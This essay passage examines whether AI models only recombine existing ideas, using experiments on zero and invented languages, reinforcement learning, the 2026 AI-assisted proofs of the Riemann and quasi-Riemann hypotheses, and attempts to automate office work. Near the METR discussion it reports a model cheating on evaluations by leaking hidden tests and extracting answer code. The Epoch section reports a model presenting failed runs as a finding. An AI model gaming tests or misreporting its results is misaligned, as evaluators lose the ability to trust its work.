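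Researchers can avoid the problem of leaked facts by using simulated data. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* describes a study at Harvard and MIT that trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned the law behind them. According to 张, the model produced a different law of gravity for each planetary system, and every one was wrong. It had learned something useful for prediction, but not the single rule that explained all the cases. However, the transformer was trained only on orbits, so it had none of the physics or mathematics that a language model, or Newton, could bring to the problem.

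### Whether a network can discover zero

Zero is a much simpler discovery than gravity, and an experimenter can control exactly how it appears in a network's training data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks on 10,000 arithmetic problems that each added or subtracted two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero was never one of those digits or the whole answer, although the digit 0 did appear at the end of numbers such as 10. The test had 1,000 problems that involved zero, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

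The main networks had 124 million weights and 12 layers, the same as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The researchers first trained some of them on English web pages to test whether language would help, because some psychologists think children use number words as placeholders before they understand them. To keep arithmetic out of this pretraining, the researchers turned most numerals into words and discarded any page that still contained mathematical symbols.

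None of the networks could handle zero after training on problems without it, whether or not they had also been trained on English. Two open models with about 1 billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed. When the researchers added 64 problems with zero to the training set, the network trained on English got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than a network without English to reach the same accuracy.

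All of these examples changed the weights, so the experiment did not test whether a network could learn zero from examples in its context. The result agrees with Byrnes's view that new concepts come from further training, but the design made the first test especially hard. No answer in the training set began with 0, so the networks learned never to write 0 straight after an equals sign. Even a network that had worked out 3 − 3 would have had a strong tendency to write something else. This doesn't explain the failures on problems like 2 + 6 + 0, where the answer is 8.

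Zeng and colleagues also repeated the experiment with each of the other digits left out. The networks did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. The networks may be interpolating, working out how a missing digit behaves from its neighbours on both sides. If so, part of the difficulty with zero comes from its place at the end of the range. The networks also had to answer without writing intermediate steps, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning would help.

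### Invented languages and unfamiliar code

A model has an easier task if someone explains the new rule in words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described invented languages in plain English to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and gave no examples of correct output. They ran Qwen both with and without written reasoning before its answer. Each model attempted each task 50 times. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

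One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical GPT-4o story. When the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the share rose to 57%. GPT-4o was evidently following the instruction, since echoing the prompt would have produced similar shares in both cases. In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb. They chose less closely related verbs when the prompt stressed that the two should have nothing to do with each other, although related words are more likely to appear together in ordinary English.

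The hardest task was a translation with about 17 constraints on vocabulary, tense, word order and punctuation. The correct answer had no characters in common with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer's similarity to the correct one from 0 to 1. The median was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, the next best, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen without written reasoning did no better than GPT-4o, so the reasoning seems to account for most of the success. This supports Byrnes's critics, who argue that writing lets a model get much further with unfamiliar material than a single pass would.

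The experiment is good evidence against the claim about surface patterns, but a weaker test of Byrnes's argument. The languages use unfamiliar symbols to express tense, possession and family relationships, which the models already understood. A model also does not have to master one of the 17 constraints before it can understand the next.

Researchers can use unfamiliar programming languages to compare learning from context with learning through the weights. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tests models on languages with very little public code, including Gleam. Some models received examples or retrieved documentation in their context. Others were fine-tuned, or briefly trained further, on code in the new language. For two Qwen models with 32 billion weights each, fine-tuning worked better than any in-context method. The fine-tuned models also often beat commercial models,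 even when those had the most helpful context.

These results support Byrnes's claim that notes are a poor substitute for changed weights. However, fine-tuning can use far more examples than a prompt usually contains, which may explain part of the difference. The models learned a new programming language better through training even though it shares most of its concepts with older ones.

In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), models' grasp of a new pattern also depended partly on how clearly the text displayed it. The paper uses artificial word endings, a version of the same scheme in code, and words from Quechua, a language of the Andes. It measures how often a model copies an answer from the examples in its context and how often it ranks the correct answer first. All ten models tested on Quechua were less accurate with the standard spelling than with words split into their parts, even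 though the underlying rules were the same.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Most of the models in these experiments were trained with little or no reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models now rely on heavily. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve problems that were previously beyond them or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

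The usual way to separate these possibilities is a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The Python test for talkie used pass@100. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 50%. With 256 attempts, the original model's chance of solving the problem at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%, so it could already solve the problem and training only made success more frequent. If the original model had no chance of success on any attempt, more attempts would not help, and a trained model that solved the problem would have gained something new.

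Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, made this comparison in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The models with reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but as k grew, the original pretrained models caught up and often overtook them. This can happen if training makes a model very reliable on some problems but eliminates its rare successes on others. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning extended the range of problems it could solve.

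With a large k, models also get credit for lucky guesses. In AIME, an American mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues read some of the models' solutions and found valid reasoning, so guessing does not explain all of their results. Guessing is also a much smaller problem in coding, where a program has to pass a series of tests.

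Later studies found cases in which reinforcement learning did add abilities. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual and on a wider variety of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that rearrange or change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names to rule out prior knowledge. They taught a model to apply each function separately, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had not seen together, and then more than two. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

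Both sets of findings can be correct, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model already solves most of the training problems now and then, training mainly makes those successes more common. New abilities are more likely when problems are just within reach and gradually become harder, so that success on one kind makes the next kind possible.

The experiment with invented functions is the more interesting result for the two-phase forecast. Combining known functions is plainly recombination, yet the model could not do it at first and improved with training. A forecaster therefore can't treat recombination as a fixed ability that present models already have. But the new ability came from changes to the weights during training, so the experiment does not show that a finished model could acquire it while in use.

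### What small models can show about frontier ones

Researchers use small models for these experiments because they can control the training data. These models are weak, so their failure to rediscover relativity is unsurprising. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a model with 7.24 billion weights from 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, and compared it with others on ARC-Easy, a test of school science unrelated to ARC-AGI. Their model scored 43% and talkie scored 56%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.55 billion weights, scored 51%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 77%.

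More old text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. For comparison, Llama-3.2-1B, one of the small models that failed to discover zero, was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. With present methods, nobody could build a model with the abilities of a 2026 frontier system and only the knowledge of 1911, so the strict form of Hassabis's test cannot yet be run.

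A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence about a large one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the size of their networks may have contributed to the negative result. Byrnes's argument about depth also suggests that size matters, since a 12-layer network would have room for only one new concept if each took ten layers, as in the earlier illustration. A small model's success is stronger evidence, because if a 13-billion-weight model can adapt a program in a notation it has never read, there is little reason to doubt that a larger model with the same kind of training could too.

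The most useful experiments would give the same test to a series of models that differ only in size. If Byrnes is right, greater size should help much less with long chains of new concepts than with separate ones. The Python test for talkie covers several model sizes, but its problems were too simple to include such chains. Frontier models are strong enough for harder tests, as the AI-generated proofs of 2026 show, but they were trained on so much text that it is hard to tell which ideas were new to them.

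## What the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show about new ideas

An open mathematical problem avoids part of this difficulty, because a model cannot have read a solution that nobody had found. Mathematicians can also check whether a proof's ingredients are new or only the way they are combined. AI systems solved so many well-known problems in 2026 that mathematics is now the hardest public test of the claim that they can only recombine existing ideas.

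### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s is a complex number. The sum has a finite value only if the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of s. Its zeros, the values of s that make it equal 0, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. If so, the usual estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by little more than √x.

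An earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis with Claude failed, but Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had unintentionally led to a weaker result. This result raised the share of zeros known to have real part 1/2 from slightly more than 5/12 to slightly more than 2/3. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

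Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and a junior fellow at Harvard, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement as a four-page note with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

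According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge set the direction and Claude proposed the key device, a chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts are an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge traces an early milestone in the proof to an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had simplified the proof of a related theorem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

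Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks that volunteers completed within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

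There is also a prose version, but it is far too long for anyone to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its length at 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary. Alpöge had first said it was more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a formal proof of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written an outline of the shorter proof and a guide to the longer one.

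The overall plan is now fairly clear. The proof makes two estimates of the same volume, V, which measures a large family of functions that come from theta lifts. Let h be a very large main term, m the number of lifts in a chain, r the error in counting primes that the proof has to limit, and E the remaining errors. One part of the argument shows that V is at most h − mr + E. Another part shows that V is at least h − E, by extending to many dimensions the fact that a nonzero whole number has size at least 1. Together they give

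mr ≤ 2E

The main term has cancelled, so nobody has to calculate it. A longer chain increases the left side in proportion to m, but it also increases E by an amount that grows with m². There is therefore a best length, and choosing it reduces the error in counting primes to the size the hypothesis requires.

Justifying these estimates takes tens of separate arguments, which number theorists are still working through. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, judges that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Soon after the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician prominent in the Lean community, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett).

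### Tao's expectation and Zador's atlas

Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March 2026 Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, thought proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had ever connected. In October Tao still considered the hypothesis beyond current AI, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later, and Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics.

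Tao was wrong about the date, but he may have been partly right about the mathematics. He had named two alternatives, a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and the proof may well contain a new connection. Kanan would probably call such a connection recombination, whereas Tao had treated it as the sort of advance that current AI could not make.

Zador, a neuroscientist, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. A proof is a path through a vast number of possible arguments, and a model that has read the literature of every field can search all those fields at once. To see whether this breadth is visible in the proofs, Zador used Claude to map five that exist in Lean. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came from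 work with AI. People found the other three: Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the 2023 proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

The atlas divides mathematics into 35 fields, which Zador obtained by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers. Software assigns each file of a proof to a field, using the name of the file and the names of the results inside it, and every step in the file goes to the same field. Zador then calculates the effective number of fields. This equals 1 if all the steps are in one field and N if they are spread evenly over N fields, and it is lower when the spread is uneven. A common formula with this property is

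effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is the share of steps in one field. If half the steps are in one field and a quarter in each of two others, the formula gives about 2.7 and not 3. The atlas also measures how closely a proof ties its fields together. Whenever one step uses another, that counts as a link, and Zador calculates the share of links that join two different fields.

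The Riemann proof spans 12 fields, and 29% of its links cross between fields. Both figures are higher than those for the Navier–Stokes proof and the three human proofs. This fits what mathematicians had told Zador about the breadth of AI proofs, but five proofs are a small sample and sorting steps by file name is crude. A proof with mostly unnecessary steps may also use fields it doesn't need, so the 76,000-line version would make a fairer comparison.

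The atlas could not reveal a new kind of mathematics, because every step has to go into one of 35 existing fields. The software would file a completely new idea under whichever field its name most resembled. The claim that the proof needed no new mathematics depends on the judgement of experts who do not yet fully understand the proof.

Wide search also describes some AI proofs better than others. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of Paul Erdős's problems about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, a leading expert on such sets, called the solution a proof from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most elegant proof of every theorem.

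### What was new in the quasi-Riemann proof

Experts understand much more about a proof that OpenAI published on 6 October. It settles the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) explains that, according to OpenAI's theorem, ζ(s) and two families of related functions have no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Before this, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

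The difference matters for counting primes. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. Ignoring smaller factors, the 7/8 theorem limits the error in the usual estimate of this number to about 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof exposed hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would have to introduce new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had invented some of the techniques the proof needed, but had not seen how to complete it.

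Others soon built on the proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) strengthens the theorem by using it as an input to its own argument. Knowing there are no zeros above 7/8 allows a better choice of one parameter, which gives a stronger bound, which allows a better choice again. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extends the result to more general number systems. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), a human author supplied the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

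The August result about zeros follows even more clearly from old methods. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, proves a bound above 2/3 by combining methods from two earlier papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and one by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. The new proof shows that the old methods were sufficient, but not that a person would have thought of combining them, because Ye already knew that the result was true and had seen one way to prove it.

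### How many problems, and of what kind

The large number of solved problems suggests that these cases are not just luck. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the largest batch, OpenAI's October release, which covers 372 problems. The model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. The results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics.

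Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. A counterexample disproves a general statement with a single exception, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many candidates, with no new theory. On average, a result in the release took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, so the model did not need a long period of study. But OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on roughly nine out of ten.

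Counterexamples can also require a lot of theory. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* explains that the model used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about the sums and products of sets of numbers.

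These totals show how much mathematics AI can now do, but not how it does it. Well-known open problems also tend to have many existing concepts to draw on, because many people have worked on them. A model that only recombined existing concepts would do best on such problems.

### Two ways to read the results

One interpretation is that the models are still recombining existing ideas, and that recombination can achieve much more than almost anyone thought. The quasi-Riemann proof and the August result fit this well. So does separate work on the equations of fluid flow, in which Alpöge and a colleague used several language models to extend a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The colleague credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made the work possible.

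On this reading, the first claim of the two-phase forecast still holds, but the first phase becomes much larger. It would include many discoveries that people had taken as proof of deep originality, and fewer tasks would require online learning.

The discoveries also do not refute Byrnes's narrower prediction about long chains of new concepts that are not in the weights. The Riemann proof contains enormous chains of new results, but a model can use an earlier result in Lean by reading its statement, without working through the proof again. If Nuccio is right, the concepts in those statements were mostly familiar. Alpöge's brain also kept changing during the months of work, so the partnership as a whole did not have fixed weights. This last argument does not apply to the October results that came from a single prompt.

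The other reading is that the distinction between recombination and new ideas no longer holds. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI before these breakthroughs that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. But he also saw a continuum between applying a known technique and developing a new one, since a new technique is arguably 100 different things put together. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) refers to the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's October papers and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them. If ideas like these count as recombination, being limited to recombination does not prevent a model from producing new ideas.

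Later use can help tell the readings apart, because a new concept should help with problems other than the one it came from. The Riemann work already provides a small example. In a footnote to his announcement, Alpöge suggested a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne about a finite-field relative of the Riemann hypothesis. An AI-generated account expanded on the suggestion, and Zhang (2026), in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*, rewrote the core of the argument so that people could follow it. An idea that carries over like this is more than a trick for a single problem, though it could still turn out to be an old method in a new setting.

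Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think the Riemann result falls short for a different reason. They argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want, but it is not evidence against the originality of the ideas, because a proof may contain a new concept that no person has yet recognised.

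For now, "only recombines" may still be a fair description of what models do in mathematics, but it has been a poor guide to which problems they will fail to solve. A forecaster who used it in early 2026 would have expected the Riemann hypothesis to be among the last problems to be solved.

### Founding a field

Neither reading settles whether a model could found a field and build on it for years. People had already posed all of these famous problems, using terms that had exact definitions, so a solution was easy to recognise, and for many of the problems a computer could check it. The founder of a field has to decide which objects deserve a name and which questions are worth asking, often long before there is an important theorem to check.

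In August Claude did something slightly closer to this. It had failed at the problem it was given, but without being asked, it wrote up the unexpected result as a paper and recommended that a number theorist examine it. That took some judgement about what was worth keeping, although the subject and its main questions were already more than a century old.

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett discusses, Tao put great value on the slower work that follows the first proof of a theorem, when mathematicians gradually find the right proof and often improve the concepts as well. Anthropic's team shortened the Riemann proof by a factor of more than 200 within days, but a shorter proof does not necessarily explain more.

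The projects have also been short. The Lean proof took about six weeks to develop, and Alpöge's work with Claude took months. Litt thought the main obstacle to good mathematical research by models was their inability to do tasks that take a person six months, though he was unsure whether they lacked anything else. The Riemann proof suggests that a model with an expert's help can now overcome part of that obstacle. Developing a field would take years of work without a fixed target, and each generation of concepts would have to support the next.

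To test this directly, researchers could give models a loosely defined subject and no theorem to prove, then check whether mathematicians or other models kept using the definitions they produced. Developers would have to keep the weights fixed throughout. If they trained new models on interim results, as they will probably do with the proofs of 2026, success would show only that a series of models can learn through retraining, which Byrnes does not deny.

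## How much work pretrained models can automate

Unlike open problems in mathematics, most paid work has no exact statement and no answer a computer can check. An employer who wants a pretrained model to do a job usually starts by dividing it into tasks and handing them over one at a time.

A clerk who pays a firm's suppliers reads invoices, compares them with orders, asks about differences and enters the payments. A pretrained model can already interpret invoices, and a harness can connect it to the firm's email and accounting software. The firm writes its rules into the context, and the agent can add notes, for example that one supplier always charges separately for delivery.

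Before release, AI companies also train their models on whole categories of valuable work. They pay doctors, lawyers and other experts to write tasks with example answers, and buy practice versions of web browsers and spreadsheets for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work on a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer pays for such training once, and every copy of the model has the skill.

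### Patel's objection: skills that people pick up on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that this method can cover whole jobs. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing the show. He had them rewrite transcripts, pick clips and help draft essays, and rated them "5/10". It troubled him more that they never got better. His human editors improved by noticing small things about what the audience liked and changing how they worked, but with a model he could only revise the instructions.

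Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

He did see some in-context learning. After he rewrote a bad paragraph himself, the next suggestion was often good. But the improvement ended with the session, and summaries helped only partly. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary.

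Patel's best-known example is a dinner conversation described in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist said she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that the training would have to match how this particular laboratory prepares its slides, and that the laboratory would need another training run for its next small task. Each run would cost more than it was worth. A human assistant can learn each task from a few comments, which Patel thinks is why employers find people so valuable.

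Some local knowledge is easier to pass on. A reader of Understanding AI points out in a discussion that a team repeating a published experiment often has to fly in someone from the original laboratory to show them where to kick the machine. Nobody had written this down, but someone who knew it could, and an agent could then keep it in its notes. Playing the saxophone is at the other extreme. The biologist's knowledge of macrophages is somewhere in between, because she could describe some of what she looks for and save labelled examples, but perhaps not enough of either.

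Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that for most useful tasks, something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding models back. In software engineering at that time, they could not match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or managed the work badly. A person learns little about a new workplace in three hours, so a lack of on-the-job learning could not explain the gap. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's transcript problem, and that companies hadn't yet turned this into an easy product.

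A commenter on the December essay suggested considering a model's copies as a group. Tens of thousands of copies could report which skills they lacked, build practice tasks and train the shared model on those tasks. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn a new job sooner. The commenter admitted that this would not work for learning to win a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The biologist's slides present the same problem on a small scale, because only one laboratory prepares them that way.

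Patel also argues that if AI companies expected models to learn on the job soon, they would not spend money training them in particular skills such as Excel. This spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies have products to sell now, and teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

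Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, because collecting the data is easy enough and worth the cost. Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He agreed that many tasks would be automated, but expected firms to keep people for the remaining work.

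### What a few points of reliability are worth

Suppose that a piece of work has n steps, a worker gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, then

chance of success = pⁿ

With 20 steps, a worker who is 95% reliable succeeds 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. At 99% the figure is 82%.

A new employee might start at 95% and reach 99% after her manager has sent back a few failures. A frozen model will be no more reliable in its sixth month than on its first day, unless its developers train it further or someone writes a note that prevents the mistakes. A page of notes could be enough if most of the mistakes come from a few local rules, such as the one about delivery charges, but it may not be enough if they come from judgements like the biologist's.

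Repairing mistakes has the same effect as making fewer. If an agent is 95% reliable at each step but finds and repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of its steps end with a mistake. Its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82% without it learning anything. This helps explain why models do so well at programming. A compiler rejects faulty code and automatic tests expose many of the remaining errors, while an editor choosing clips for a podcast has no such test.

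### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed experts in the relevant field to get the human times. The model itself may take much more or much less time on the same tasks.

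Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, and the horizon shrinks quickly at higher standards. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports METR's figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. To connect this with the 20-step example, suppose that a fatal mistake is equally likely in every minute of work. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h,

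chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

GPT-5's 80% horizon should then have been about 44 minutes. The real figure was lower, so the model must also have failed at some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. On the same assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this compared with her forecast. In January 2026, the record was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. She guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks. However, METR had few tasks that long and had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,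 so the improvement on the previous record could have been almost nothing or huge.

The measurements then became even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. They detected cheating more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that public models were also getting harder to measure.

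Finished projects give a clearer idea of what supervised agents can do. Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer, supported by a team, directed most of GitHub's rewrite. He put the cost of the AI at about $120,000 and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

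Nobody could have done either project by hand in 12 hours, so a time horizon does not limit what a supervised agent can achieve. Rewriting a program also suits a frozen model unusually well, because the old version defines what the new one should do, a computer can compare the two, and the work divides into thousands of pieces that require little knowledge of the company's practices.

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules for a simulated nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. If the results for each day were independent, the best model would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time.

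### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

A pretrained model's failure at a task points to missing online learning if a capable newcomer with the same instructions would also have failed at first and then improved with practice. If the newcomer would have succeeded on the first day, the model lacks something else.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which makes the models' failures easier to judge. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

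Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Two Claude models met the standard for an outside contractor in analysing a data centre.

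Some of the mistakes reflected weak judgement rather than a lack of local knowledge. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities, where a careful newcomer would have suspected the set-up.

A design task is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with far too much in it, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. Designers learn a house style from months of comments, which fits Patel's argument, but a good designer would probably have noticed on the first day that the chart was too crowded.

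In November the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This would be a problem even for a system that could change its own weights, because the system might reinforce the wrong habits. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt similarly wrote that current models need to recognise good work reliably and learn more from each example before they can learn as people do.

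Epoch gave each model only one attempt, so its test cannot show how much a model would improve with a manager's corrections and a growing file of notes. The results are therefore poor evidence for or against Patel's main claim. However, Epoch now partly automates one basic chart-making task in its daily work without any learning on the job. It dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

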